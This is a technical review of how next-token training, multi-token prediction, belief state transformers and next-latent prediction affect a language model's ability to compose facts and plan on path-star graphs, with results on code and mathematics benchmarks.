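A path-star model can succeed by knowing only roughly which nodes belong together, but questions about people and places usually need an exact intermediate answer. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) studied such questions in an artificial world of two separate groups of 500 entities. Each entity had ten relations, from a shared list of 50, and each relation linked it to another entity in the same group.

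A single fact has the form "a's r is b", and a two-fact sentence has the form "a's r1's r2 is c". For example, the facts "Ana's mother is Rosa" and "Rosa's birthplace is Lima" combine into "Ana's mother's birthplace is Lima". Rosa is the bridge, the intermediate entity that the model has to identify but the sentence never names. The training data contained all the single facts from both groups, but two-fact sentences from only the first group. The main test used two-fact questions from the second group, so none of the bridges in those questions had served as a bridge in training.

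The targets under ordinary next-token training show where the difficulty arises:

| Position | Token the model reads | Target under next-token loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana (a) | 's |
| 2 | 's | mother (r1) |
| 3 | mother (r1) | 's |
| 4 | 's | birthplace (r2) |
| 5 | birthplace (r2) | is |
| 6 | is | Lima (c) |

By position 4, the model has read "Ana's mother's", which is enough to identify Rosa, but its target is the next word, "birthplace". In the single-fact sentence "Ana's mother is Rosa", position 4 holds "is" and the target is "Rosa". The two kinds of sentence therefore train the same position to produce different outputs from the same description.

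The effect is especially severe in Baton-H, a network that Zhang and Chen designed. It runs the same four transformer blocks twice, so both lookups can use the same stored facts. Between passes, it converts the prediction at each position back into a token embedding and makes it available to later positions. If position 4 predicts Rosa, the second pass can look up Rosa's birthplace as it would in a single-fact sentence, but if position 4 predicts "birthplace", the second pass receives a relation instead of a person.

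Zhang and Chen first trained Baton-H with a loss on the final answer alone, which leaves position 4 free to predict the bridge. They then used the full next-token loss, and finally the same loss without the target r2 at position 4. They also tested Baton-Q0, a variant that computes the bridge in a separate stream of vectors with no targets of its own. The figures are average percentages of correct answers on unseen bridges, with the range across runs in brackets. The final level is the average over the last 500 of 3,000 passes through the data.

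| Model and training | Peak | Final level |
|---|---|---|
| Baton-H, answer only | 100 (99–100) | at least 96 |
| Baton-H, next-token loss | 0 | 0 |
| Baton-H, next-token loss without r2 | 93 (81–98) | 6 (1–13) |
| Baton-Q0, answer only | 99 (98–100) | 99 (96–100) |
| Baton-Q0, next-token loss | 78 (50–98) | 49 (14–86) |

Removing the r2 target raised peak accuracy for Baton-H from zero to between 81% and 98%. It also raised accuracy on new questions about familiar bridges from at most 4% to at least 99%, so the r2 target had prevented the model from composing facts at all, not only from doing so with new entities.

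This failure differs from the one in the path-star task, where the local shortcut removes the signal that could have taught the hidden step. In this case, a strong signal trains the position that should perform the hidden step to output something else.

The conflict is unusually sharp in Baton-H because the second pass receives only what the position predicts. An ordinary transformer passes on its whole internal vector, which could represent Rosa and still predict "birthplace". Predicting r2 well requires some information about the bridge, since identifying the bridge narrows 50 relations down to ten and reduces the loss at that position from $\ln 50 \approx 3.91$ to $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ nats. So the r2 target may train a model to identify the bridge internally, even though it stops Baton-H from passing the bridge to the second pass. When Monea and colleagues separated prediction from storage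 in ordinary language models, the loss fell only slightly, which also suggests that the conflict is milder in standard designs.

However, standard designs did not do better on this task. An eight-layer transformer and a plain looped transformer answered at most 1.2% of the questions about unseen bridges, even when the answer was the only target. Zhang and Chen attribute the eight-layer model's failure to its separate layers. The later layers need their own copy of each fact for the second lookup, but training doesn't put a fact there if its subject has never served as a bridge. The next-token loss therefore can't be the main reason these models fail.

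### Why the ability later declines

Baton-Q0 avoids the conflict at position 4. Under next-token loss, it learns to answer questions about unseen bridges, then loses much of that ability as training continues. Most of the loss occurs in the second lookup, when the model already has the bridge and needs the answer. In 17 of 18 runs with next-token targets, the model still identified the right bridge for 86% to 100% of the test questions at the end of training. It also answered all the single-fact questions from the second group correctly, so it had not forgotten the facts. Supplying the true bridge by hand raised accuracy by at most 18 percentage points.

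Memorization was one possible cause of the decline in accuracy. The training set contained only a fifth of the possible two-fact sentences from the first group, so on average only about two of the ten possible relations followed a phrase like "Ana's mother's". A model can lower its loss by memorizing which ones appeared. To remove this incentive, Zhang and Chen replaced the observed next tokens with probabilities that treat all entities alike. For instance, each of the mother's ten relations had a target probability of 1/10. The average peak accuracy rose from 78% to 93%, but accuracy still fell to 58% by the end of training. The decline therefore doesn't require the model to memorize which relations appeared.

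When they kept these even probabilities but trained the model to predict only the answer in two-fact sentences, accuracy stayed at 99% to 100% in all six runs. Doing the same for single-fact sentences did not help. So training the model to predict the words before the answer in two-fact sentences causes the decline, even when the target probabilities are fair. How this training damages the second lookup is unknown. The experiments also used small models and one sentence template, so they can't show whether the same decline occurs in ordinary text.

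### What would reconcile the results

The path-star success and the failure in *ALPINE* are the hardest results to reconcile, because both involve paths through one memorized graph. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* suggests that the *ALPINE* models failed because they trained only on paths, without separate examples of edges. This is probably not the whole reason. In a test on a ten-node graph, Wang and colleagues included every edge as its own path, and their simplified model still learned only the connections it had observed. But its embeddings were fixed, so it could not have formed a geometry. Feng and colleagues, who follow the *ALPINE* setup, also included every directly connected pair in the training set.

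Those examples all run forwards, and forward edges alone were not enough on the large path-star graphs, so it would be useful to test the effect of adding reversed edges to the *ALPINE* data. If accuracy improved on the pairs that need chaining, the original failure would be due more to how the models learned the graph than to a general inability to chain.

The result may also depend on the kind of question. In a path-star graph, finding the first node only requires knowing which nodes share an arm, and similarity between embeddings can represent that directly. Reachability in a general directed graph also depends on order, since B may lead to E when E does not lead to B. This could be why Roy and Saparov's models struggled with separate chains, where they had to judge both whether two nodes were on the same chain and which came first. Results on a harder version of the path-star task, in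 which the arms branched at every node, give this view some support. Transformers still beat chance, but they did worse when the test paths lay in branches with no training paths.

Two-fact questions require still more precision. Each entity in Zhang and Chen's world has ten relations, and so does each bridge, so 100 two-step chains start from every entity. An embedding that only places Ana near everything two steps away can't single out her mother's birthplace. The model has to identify one bridge and then follow one relation from it. Zhang and Chen taught each fact in one direction only, so their experiments don't show whether the failure comes from the need for precision or from the lack of reversed facts. If models still failed on unseen bridges after learning every fact in both directions, the need for an exact intermediate answer would be the more likely obstacle.

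## What changes when the model predicts several future tokens?

Multi-token prediction can raise a model's accuracy on path-star graphs from chance to 100%, and it often makes large language models better at code and mathematics. In small models, it tends to make general language ability slightly worse. One likely reason for the difference is that the question fully determines the later nodes of a path-star arm, whereas much ordinary text can't be predicted even a few tokens ahead.

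If the model predicts $n$ tokens at each position, the loss is

$$L_n = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p^{(i)}_\theta(x_{t+i} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t).$$

With $n = 1$, this is the next-token loss. Each $p^{(i)}$ comes from its own output network, called a head, and all the heads share the layers below them, called the trunk. After training, the model can generate text with the next-token head alone. Any improvement in that text must then come from how training on the extra targets changed the trunk.

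### Parallel heads and sequential modules

*Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi et al., 2024) extended the method to large decoder-only models. Its prediction heads work in parallel, and each is a single transformer layer that reads the trunk's output and predicts the token at one fixed distance, without access to the tokens in between.

Parallel heads can't represent how future tokens depend on each other. Suppose a model gives equal probability to two path-star arms, one beginning with a and b, the other with a′ and b′. The first head assigns probability 1/2 to each of a and a′, and the second does the same for b and b′. Sampling from both heads would produce a mismatched pair, such as a and b′, half the time. This matters only if the model uses heads other than the next-token head to generate text.

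DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has sequential modules instead. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the first module combines the trunk's vector $h_t$ with the embedding of the correct next token:

$$h'_t = M\,[\,\text{norm}(h_t);\ \text{norm}(\text{Emb}(x_{t+1}))\,].$$

Here $M$ is a learned matrix. A transformer block then processes these vectors, and the model's usual output layer predicts $x_{t+2}$. A second module would also receive $x_{t+2}$ and predict $x_{t+3}$. Several later models, including MiMo, GLM, LongCat and Qwen3-Next, have adopted this design, as *Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) notes.

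Sequential modules capture the dependence between future tokens, but they also make the local shortcut available again. On the arm s → a → b → c → g, a parallel head at s has to predict b from the question alone. A sequential module at the same position also receives the token a, so it can find b by looking up the edge that leaves a. Sequential modules should therefore be worse than parallel heads at teaching the backward search, even though they model the text more faithfully.

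### What an extra target teaches the trunk

The extra target requires the model to predict b before teacher forcing has revealed a, when it can find b reliably only by working back from the goal. Training on this target can therefore reinforce a computation that the next-token loss on b does not.

Gloeckle and colleagues observed something similar with a simpler skill. They trained small models on children's stories and tested them on stories whose characters had random two-token names. Given the first token of a name, a model could predict the second by looking up an earlier occurrence of the name. Models with up to 30 million parameters (not counting embeddings) learned this lookup far better when they were trained to predict two tokens at once instead of one. The advantage disappeared at 100 million parameters and above. Training mostly on books, which taught the lookup early, also removed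 the advantage for all but the two smallest models, so better data could replace the extra target in this case.

They also offer a more general explanation, based on choice points, tokens that are hard to predict and determine much of what follows. With next-token loss, only one prediction depends on foreseeing such a choice. With $n$ targets, $n(n+1)/2$ predictions do, because several positions before the choice have targets at or beyond it. For $n = 4$, that makes ten. In terms of entropy $H$ and mutual information $I$, if $X$ is the next token and $Y$ the one after it,

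$$H(X) + H(Y) = H(X \mid Y) + 2I(X;Y) + H(Y \mid X).$$

The last term is set aside because it appears again at the next position. The remaining terms count the mutual information of $X$ and $Y$ twice, whereas $H(X)$ counts it once.

However, greater weight can't explain the success on path-star graphs, because the first-node gradients cancel across examples and would still cancel if they were all multiplied by ten. An extra target has to add something the model can learn sooner.

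### Learning connections that no training path contains

Extra targets can also help when the graph is stored in the weights. In *ALPINE*, next-token training taught the model that a node can reach a target only if the node appeared on a training path to that target. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* adds a second prediction to the same simplified transformer. The next-node score is still a sum of an adjacency entry and a reachability entry, and a transfer matrix $R$ converts these scores into scores for the node $m$ two steps ahead:

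$$\text{score}_2(m) = \sum_k \left(W^M_{i,k} + W^V_{t,k}\right) R_{k,m}.$$

The best way to use $R$ is to store which nodes have an edge to which, because a node two steps ahead must be a neighbour of the next node. The gradient of the second loss for a reachability entry is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{second}}}{\partial W^V_{t,k}} = \sum_{i,m} \left(N_{i,t}\,\hat{p}(m \mid i,t) - N_{i,t,m}\right) R_{k,m},$$

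where $N_{i,t,m}$ counts the times a training path to $t$ reaches $m$ two steps after $i$, $N_{i,t}$ is the total over all $m$, and $\hat{p}$ is the model's prediction.

Suppose the training data contain the path F → G → C → E and the edge B → C, but no training path to E passes through B. At F, the model is trained to predict C as the second token ahead. If it gives C too little probability, training raises the scores of the nodes with an edge to C, which are G and B. This raises B's reachability entry for E, which next-token loss would never have done. The change is correct, because B can reach E through C. But the same gradient also raises the adjacency entry from F to B, an edge that doesn't exist.

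The benefit was larger than the harm in the paper's simplified model, where the researchers fixed $R$ to the true edges. Reachability entries that only the second loss could teach had an average weight of 0.34, compared with 0.63 for connections in the training paths. False edges of this kind reached 0.16, compared with 1.90 for true ones.

The researchers then trained one-layer transformers on graphs of 100 nodes. The columns for two and three missing links cover test pairs where the model must take that many steps from the source before it reaches a node seen on a training path to the target. The Blocksworld figures are for the largest training set. All figures are percentages of correct paths.

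| Training | Two missing links | Three missing links | Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 63.8 | 30.8 | 77.9 |
| Two tokens, parallel heads | 66.4 | 36.1 | 76.3 |
| Two tokens, sequential modules | 67.8 | 31.9 | 80.2 |
| Two tokens, enhanced transfer layer | 72.6 | 43.8 | 85.7 |

The enhanced version adds the true next node's embedding to the transfer layer's input and replaces the matrix with a six-layer transformer. It shows that revealing the next node, though sometimes harmful, helps when the graph is fixed, because the transfer layer can better learn the edges and then pass a more accurate gradient back to the trunk.

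Predicting more tokens did not help the plain parallel heads. With three tokens, accuracy on pairs with two missing links was 62.2%, lower than with next-token training. Results also depended on the size of the model's vectors. On graphs of 300 nodes, two-token prediction scored 50.1% with vectors of 120 dimensions, compared with 56.2% for next-token training. With 320 dimensions, it scored 57.5%, compared with 55.9%. The researchers suggest that signals from different targets conflict when the vectors are too small to represent all the nodes.

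### Results in language models

A similar dependence on size appears in language models. Gloeckle and colleagues trained models with 300 million to 13 billion parameters on code. Multi-token prediction hurt the smallest, but the 13-billion-parameter model solved 12% more problems on HumanEval and 17% more on MBPP, two tests of Python programming. With 7 billion parameters, the best number of tokens was four. These are the percentages of problems solved on the first attempt:

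| Tokens predicted | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 30.0 | 30.3 | 33.8 | 31.9 | 30.7 |
| HumanEval | 22.8 | 22.2 | 24.0 | 20.6 | 20.0 |

The best number of future tokens to predict depends on how much text each token contains. When the model read single bytes instead of tokens, predicting eight bytes at a time raised the MBPP score from 19.3% to 32.3%, while predicting 32 raised it only to 23.0%.

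The results on natural language were mixed. Predicting two tokens made no difference on multiple-choice tests, and predicting four made the scores slightly worse. Both methods improved summaries. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, two-token prediction did better than next-token prediction after 200 billion training tokens but worse after 500 billion.

To keep the number of parameters equal, Gloeckle and colleagues removed one trunk layer for each extra head. A model trained to predict four tokens at once therefore uses three fewer layers than the ordinary next-token model when it generates text with only its next-token head. This makes its gains on code more impressive and may explain some of its losses on other tasks.

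DeepSeek instead added one module to an unchanged model. The table shows its comparison at two model sizes, with scores in percent. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Benchmark | 15.7 billion parameters: without → with | 228.7 billion parameters: without → with |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 20.7 → 26.8 | 44.5 → 53.7 |
| MBPP | 35.8 → 36.8 | 61.6 → 62.2 |
| GSM8K | 25.4 → 31.4 | 72.3 → 74.0 |
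| MMLU | 50.0 → 53.3 | 67.5 → 66.6 |

The gains are widespread but uneven. The HumanEval score rose by 9.2 points, which is only about 15 of its 164 problems, and the score on MBPP, which also tests Python, barely changed. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out that the comparison doesn't account for the computation the module adds during training.

A smaller trunk can't be the only reason small models do worse. *LightMTP* (Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues, 2026) trained models of about 1.5 billion parameters and gave those with extra token-predicting heads or modules 12% to 21% more text to make up for their added parameters. Next-token training still scored highest of these methods on a suite of 22 language tasks, at 40.4%. Parallel heads scored 39.3% or 39.9%, depending on their design, and sequential modules scored 35.8%.

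The order reversed on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, where next-token training scored 46.4% and parallel linear heads that predicted eight tokens scored 58.9%. Czinczoll and colleagues also checked after each equation whether the remaining numbers could still produce the target. Models with parallel heads or sequential modules kept the target reachable more often, starting with the first equation. Some of the improvement therefore came from choosing better equations, not just from more accurate arithmetic.

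Czinczoll and colleagues also found a trade-off inside these models when they trained linear classifiers to read later tokens from the last layer's vectors. Extra targets generally made tokens two or more places ahead easier to read, but made the next token harder to predict. Rofin and colleagues found with Gemma 2 that a readable future token doesn't prove the model computed it for later use. But in this case, training directly rewarded the model for making that information available.

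### Faster decoding is a separate benefit

Developers also use the extra heads to generate text faster. The heads draft several tokens, the full model checks them in one pass, and the program keeps the tokens before the first one the model rejects. Drafting this way doesn't change the output. With four-token prediction, Gloeckle and colleagues made generation 3 times as fast on code and 2.7 times as fast on text. DeepSeek-V3 drafts one extra token and accepts it 80% to 90% of the time, which makes generation 1.8 times as fast, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025).

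A high acceptance rate is weak evidence of planning, since the easiest tokens to draft are those that follow almost automatically from the text so far. Training can also improve a model's text without making decoding faster. Aynetdinov and Akbik (2025), in *Pre-Training Curriculum for Multi-Token Prediction in Language Models*, found that small models did better when the number of target tokens changed during training. Starting with one target and adding more improved the text and kept the faster decoding. Starting with several and ending with one improved the text further but gave no gain in speed. This suggests that extra targets early in training can benefit the trunk even after the extra heads have lost their ability to draft.

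Training a model for speed can also affect its quality. *SEED* (Lin, Pynadath and Zhang, 2026) adds a loss that teaches a model's last few layers to draft tokens on their own. Generation became up to 2.7 times as fast on average, and quality stayed the same or improved. The model's vectors also held more information about future tokens.

### Leaps, registers, rankings and adaptive depth

Later variants try to extend the range of multi-token prediction or make it more efficient. In *L-MTP*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2025) use four heads to predict the tokens 1, 3, 5 and 7 places ahead. During decoding, predictions made one position earlier fill in the skipped tokens, which made existing multi-token models 22% faster. On mathematics, code and general tasks, these heads did better in most cases than heads that predict consecutive tokens.

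Leaping over tokens might be a poor fit for the path-star task. On the arm s → a → b → c → g, the heads at s would predict a, which takes three lookups back from the goal, and c, which takes one. No target would require exactly two, because the model predicts b only after a is visible and can then look it up from a. If models need to learn from a gradual series of shorter searches, this gap should make learning harder.

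Gerontopoulos, Gidaris and Komodakis (2025), in *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers*, use register tokens instead of extra heads. During training, they insert a register after each ordinary token and train it to predict the token $d$ places ahead, with $d$ chosen at random for each sequence. The register's position code indicates how far ahead to predict. Registers can attend to earlier ordinary tokens, but ordinary tokens can't attend to registers, so the model can generate text without registers.

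In fine-tuning experiments on Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, registers raised the GSM8K score from 38.9% to 42.1%, while parallel heads reached 40.7% at best. Training the baseline for longer to match the added computation did not close the gap. On a larger training set, heads that predicted four tokens scored slightly below next-token training (65.5% against 66.1%), while registers with the same range reached 68.3%.

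Registers also enabled GPT-2 large to solve path-star graphs of several shapes. The ordinary tokens still had normal teacher forcing, so the model could still use the shortcut at those positions. The vector that predicts the next node doesn't have to hold the later nodes, since the register has its own vector. Both vectors are computed using the same model weights and the same vectors of earlier tokens. This fits the idea that a model learns short searches at one position and reuses the same weights at another.

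In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025) argue that predicting exact distant tokens is too hard. They train the model to rank upcoming tokens by how soon each will appear. A token that next appears $d$ places ahead gets the score $W - d$, where $W$ is the window size, and a softmax turns the scores into target weights. If the upcoming tokens are all different, the nearest gets about 63% of the weight, the next 23%, then 9% and 3%. The tenth gets less than 0.01%, so tokens beyond the first few contribute little to the loss, even though the window in their experiments is as long as the whole sequence.

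At 7 billion parameters, ranking raised the score on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, from 24.3% to 30.9%. Parallel heads scored 23.4% and sequential modules 18.5%. Ranking needs only one extra output layer and leaves the trunk intact, but the researchers again removed three trunk layers from the models with heads or modules to match parameter counts. Part of the difference may therefore come from the shallower trunks.

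In the star-graph tests, only ranking succeeded. Sequential modules failed, as expected when the shortcut remains open. Parallel heads also failed, which seems to contradict Huang and colleagues' success, but their heads were linear. Here each head had its own transformer layer, as in Ahn and colleagues' unsuccessful runs.

Extra targets can also reach too far ahead. *AdaMTP* (Cui, Shi and colleagues, 2026) argues that predicting across a point of sudden uncertainty, such as the start of a new idea, sends noisy gradients into the trunk. The method uses the original model to find these points and divides the text into groups there. From a token inside a group, the model predicts only the rest of that group, and from the last token, it predicts the next group. When three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters were fine-tuned, predicting a fixed number of tokens gave average scores 0.4 to 1.3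 points below next-token training, while the adaptive method scored 0.3 to 0.5 points above next-token training.

This keeps the most useful of the predictions that depend on a hard choice, the kind Gloeckle and colleagues consider most valuable, because the model still has to predict the choice and its consequences from the token just before it. In the path-star task, that token is the start node.

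Czinczoll and colleagues add a small network that predicts the model's own internal vectors at later positions, rather than exact tokens. Their best version reached 56.7% on Countdown, close to the best parallel heads, and general language scores stayed about level with next-token training. Much of the benefit for planning therefore doesn't require the model to predict distant tokens exactly.

### Where the benefit comes from

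Extra targets might help on the path-star task by blocking the shortcut, adding easier sub-problems, or sending a cleaner gradient to the early layers.

Blocking the shortcut isn't enough, because models still fail when the first node is their only target. Extra targets also help on Huang and colleagues' binary trees, which have no shortcut.

The argument that predicting several tokens gives cleaner gradients is weaker in practice than in Huang and colleagues' proof, because the prediction heads usually come after the whole trunk. According to Cui and colleagues, the gradients from extra targets can even be noisier than the next-token gradient in ordinary text.

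The explanation that fits the results best is that the successful methods give the model easier sub-problems. Registers, rankings and parallel heads all give it shorter backward searches, while sequential modules mostly don't. Still, every successful method also makes the model predict later nodes before seeing their predecessors, so these comparisons can't fully separate the explanations.

A more direct test would use path-star graphs whose arms have eight nodes after the start, so that the first node is seven lookups back from the goal. Three models would each train with the usual next-token loss plus one extra prediction per graph, made at the position where the model predicts the first node. One model would always predict the second node, which is six lookups back from the goal. Another would always predict the goal, which needs no lookups. The third would predict a later node picked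 at random, which would need between zero and six lookups.

If blocking the shortcut were enough, the second node should work as well as the random one as a target. If a signal to attend to the goal were enough, the goal alone should work. If the model needs a series of easier searches, only the random target should work. Repeating the test with the extra output attached to an early layer, and then to the last, would show how much the gradient's route matters.

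## Does it help to predict a summary of the future or change the order of prediction?

Several methods of this kind solve path-star graphs that models trained on next-token prediction fail to solve, and some also help with arithmetic puzzles and code. Their effect on performance in ordinary language is small and sometimes negative.

These methods respond to two limits of multi-token prediction. The goal may lie beyond the last token that the extra heads predict, and a model usually can't predict distant tokens exactly. Partway through a detective story, it might predict that the butler will confess, but not the words he will use. In *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2026) measured the first limit on graphs with two arms. When the arms had five nodes after the start, accuracy was 66% with one extra head and 98% with three. When the arms had seven, accuracy was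 48% even with four extra heads, which is about chance.

### Predicting from both ends

The belief state transformer, which Hu and colleagues introduced, learns to predict both forwards and backwards. Each training example splits a sequence into a beginning (the prefix), an ending (the suffix) and a hidden gap between them. A forward encoder turns the prefix into a vector $f_t$, and a backward encoder turns the suffix into a vector $b_{t+k}$. From these two vectors alone, an output network predicts the first and last tokens of the gap. The loss is

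$$-\log p_{\text{next}}(x_{t+1} \mid f_t, b_{t+k}) \;-\; \log p_{\text{prev}}(x_{t+k-1} \mid f_t, b_{t+k}),$$

averaged over the possible pairs of prefix and suffix. To generate text, the model uses a fixed vector that stands for an empty suffix, so it needs only the forward encoder and writes from left to right as usual.

If the predictions are perfect, $f_t$ must be a belief state. The proof applies the chain rule from right to left:

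$$p(x_{t+1}, \dots, x_T \mid \text{prefix}) = p(x_T \mid \text{prefix})\; p(x_{T-1} \mid \text{prefix}, x_T) \cdots p(x_{t+1} \mid \text{prefix}, x_{t+2}, \dots, x_T).$$

The backward prediction supplies every factor on the right-hand side. Since the output network receives information about the prefix only through $f_t$, that vector must contain everything in the prefix that matters for the future.

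Predicting later tokens separately can miss how they depend on each other, as an example from Ahn and colleagues shows. A sequence begins with four random bits. The next three bits repeat the first three if the fourth is 1 and flip them if it is 0. Suppose the model has read only the first three bits, which are 1, 0, 0. The last three will be either 1, 0, 0 or 0, 1, 1, with equal probability. Each of them has a 50% chance of being 1, so parallel heads can give exactly the right probabilities even if the model has kept no information about the first three bits. A belief state transformer that is also given the final 1, 1 has to predict that a 0 came before them, which it can do only if $f_t$ has kept the first three bits.

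On the path-star arm s → a → b → c → g, the output network must predict c when the suffix is g, and b when the suffix is c, g. Neither the output network nor the backward encoder has access to the edge list, so $f_t$ must encode the arm or enough of the graph to reconstruct it. Hu and colleagues found that small classifiers could recover every later node from this vector. The nodes nearest the goal became recoverable first, and GPT-2 large had learned the nodes in the same order without teacher forcing.

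The model solved graphs with two arms of four nodes after the start, five arms of four, and two arms of 19. In the same experiments, teacherless training solved only the first. Removing either the backward encoder or the backward prediction returned accuracy to chance. The backward prediction resembles training on reversed answers, which Bachmann and Nagarajan had already found easy, but here the forward encoder must store what it learns in the vector the model later uses to write the first node.

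The theorem assumes perfect predictions, so it doesn't explain why gradient descent succeeds. Training was also slow. On children's stories, the original version completed about 0.2 updates per second, compared with 3.1 for an ordinary transformer, and its next-token loss was higher (1.013 versus 0.929). A later version with shared encoders and only 2% of the prefix-suffix pairs reached 0.8 updates per second and a loss of 0.926.

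### Joint prediction

Ahn and colleagues sought a similar effect at lower cost. Their joint prediction adds one small attention layer to an ordinary transformer. At each position, this layer receives the transformer's vector $h_t$ and the next few correct tokens, and predicts the token after them:

$$-\log p(x_{t+i+1} \mid h_t, x_{t+1}, \dots, x_{t+i}).$$

The layer can't read earlier text directly. In the example with the bits, if the layer receives 0 as the fourth bit, it must predict the opposite of the first bit, which it can do only if $h_t$ stores the first bit. The sequential modules in DeepSeek-V3 also receive revealed tokens, but they can attend to earlier positions and find the first bit there.

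At s, the small layer receives a and has to predict b, but it can't take the local shortcut because it can't look up the edge from a to b. So revealing the correct preceding node does little harm if the part of the network that receives it has no access to the edges.

Joint prediction solved graphs with two arms of four nodes and the two larger kinds of graph on which parallel heads had failed. It increased the number of parameters from 10.7 million to 11.3 million. Its guarantee covers only the tokens inside its window. It also slightly worsened next-token prediction on web text, raising the loss from 3.06 to 3.10 with one extra token and to 3.12 with four.

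Both methods did worse under harder conditions. Ahn and colleagues had trained on fresh graphs with 50 possible node numbers. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) used Bachmann and Nagarajan's conditions, with a fixed training set and 100 possible node numbers. The belief state transformer still solved graphs with five arms of four nodes each but began to fail on graphs with seven arms of six nodes each. Joint prediction also failed to solve some graph shapes.

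### Summaries of the future

Mahajan and colleagues train a single extra head to predict a summary of the upcoming text. Their simpler summary is a bag of words, which lists the tokens that will appear in a future window but not their order. The head estimates the probability that each token in the vocabulary will appear in that window.

On the two-armed graphs, predicting the bag of words reached 100% accuracy with both five and seven nodes after the start. Multi-token prediction with four extra heads also gives the model easier sub-problems. With seven nodes, the heads' targets across the different positions include the goal and the nodes one to five lookups back from it. Yet accuracy stayed at chance, so a complete series of easier searches isn't always enough. The series may be easier to use in the bag of words because the model gets it all at once, at the position where it chooses the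 first node.

A bag of words also includes tokens that the model cannot predict. Mahajan and colleagues tested the effect of this on a version of Nagarajan and colleagues' sibling task with several unrelated families in each sequence. A family's parent helps predict its siblings, but the other families are irrelevant. The bag of words sped up learning when there were few families and lost its advantage when there were more than six.

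Their second version replaces the word list with a learned summary. They first train another language model to read text from right to left. The ordinary model's extra head then learns to predict the internal vector that this reverse model computes from the later text. Because the reverse model uses that text to predict the token before it, its vector should keep what is relevant to the current passage. This version learned the families faster than next-token training at every size tested.

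The researchers then trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. The table gives scores in percent. ARC contains multiple-choice science questions, and MATH contains competition math problems. A math or coding problem counts as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds.

| Benchmark | Next token | One extra token | Bag of 12 tokens | Bag of 100 tokens | Learned summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
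| ARC-Easy | 71.8 | 73.6 | 73.7 | 66.2 | 76.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 53.1 | 55.2 | 56.2 | 45.9 | 55.9 |
| GSM8K | 71.6 | 67.8 | 69.9 | 71.4 | 70.5 |
| MATH | 34.2 | 30.9 | 33.1 | 33.1 | 35.1 |
| MBPP | 65.7 | 67.2 | 66.9 | 67.1 | 68.3 |
| HumanEval+ | 47.8 | 54.1 | 50.8 | 50.0 | 54.1 |

The learned summary did better than next-token training on every benchmark except GSM8K, though the gain on MATH is within the margin of error. Learning the summary also roughly doubled the training computation, because the reverse model was as large as the main one, so the comparison holds the data constant but not the computation. At 3 billion parameters, the sequential modules did better than the learned summary on most tasks.

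Czinczoll and colleagues found that learned summaries could be unstable. In their models of about 1.5 billion parameters, general language scores stayed close to those of next-token training. But average accuracy on Countdown was 34.9%, compared with 46.4% for next-token training, because accuracy collapsed late in two of three runs.

### Predicting the model's own later states

Next-latent prediction, the method that Teoh and colleagues propose, needs no second language model. A small network $P$ receives the transformer's current final vector and the correct next token, and predicts the transformer's next vector:

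$$\hat{h}_{t+1} = P(h_t, x_{t+1}).$$

The training program adds the distance between $\hat{h}_{t+1}$ and the actual $h_{t+1}$ to the next-token loss. It treats the actual vector as a fixed target, so the transformer can't reduce this distance by making the target easier to predict. Another term penalizes differences between the token probabilities computed from the two vectors.

This passes information about the future backwards one step at a time. On the arm s → a → b → c → g, the vector at a has to contain b to predict it. The network $P$ takes only the vector at s and the token a as input, so the vector at s must also contain the information $P$ needs to work out b. The same requirement links the vector at a to the vector at b, and the vector at b to the vector at c. If all the predictions are perfect, each vector is a belief state, because the model can decode a token, compute the next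 vector from the current vector and that token, and repeat until the end.

The vector at s could store every arm instead of only the right one. Storing one arm takes less space, which may be why Teoh and colleagues found that smaller vectors helped on path-star graphs and Countdown. Their method solved nearly all graphs of each shape they tested, including graphs with seven arms, each with six nodes after the start.

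It also did well on Countdown, where next-token training reached 33.1% and the belief state transformer 42.3%. The table shows percentage accuracy for different prediction horizons.

| Method | 1 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel heads | 39.2 | 49.7 | 57.3 |
| Joint prediction | 39.0 | 49.4 | 55.0 |
| Next-latent prediction | 54.8 | 57.6 | 58.7 |

Next-latent prediction has a large advantage at a short horizon, but the advantage almost disappears once parallel heads predict eight tokens. The method is therefore most attractive when predicting longer windows would take too much compute.

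In another test, models trained on taxi routes through Manhattan had to reach a destination despite frequent random detours. Models trained with next-token prediction produced a valid route in 85% of cases, and those trained with next-latent prediction or parallel heads did so in 95%. In language models with 1.3 billion parameters, next-latent prediction slightly worsened perplexity on web text, from 10.52 to 10.83 or 10.88, depending on the horizon. The average score on multiple-choice tests was 58.8% for both next-token training and next-latent prediction with the shorter horizon, and 59.2% with the longer horizon.

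Czinczoll and colleagues call their version of this method LightMTP. Its targets are vectors from a layer two-thirds of the way up the transformer, and its extra network doesn't receive the tokens in between as input. One variant predicts a single later vector, and the other predicts every vector up to the horizon. The extra network adds at most 1% to the parameter count.

Its gains on Countdown carried over to code but hardly to school mathematics. After fine-tuning on MBPP, the variant with several targets solved 23.3% of problems within ten attempts, compared with 15.2% for next-token training and 21.9% for linear parallel heads. On GSM8K, the single-target variant produced the right answer somewhere in its output for 43.8% of problems, compared with 42.0%. When the answer also had to follow the required format, the scores were 5.7% and 4.9%, a difference smaller than the variation between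 runs.

Predicting states one step at a time lets errors accumulate over long distances. *Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models* (Shi, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) adds a slower level to next-latent prediction. An attention layer combines several recent vectors into one summary, and a second network predicts the summary one window later without seeing the tokens in between. The slower level is used only for training and is removed for ordinary generation.

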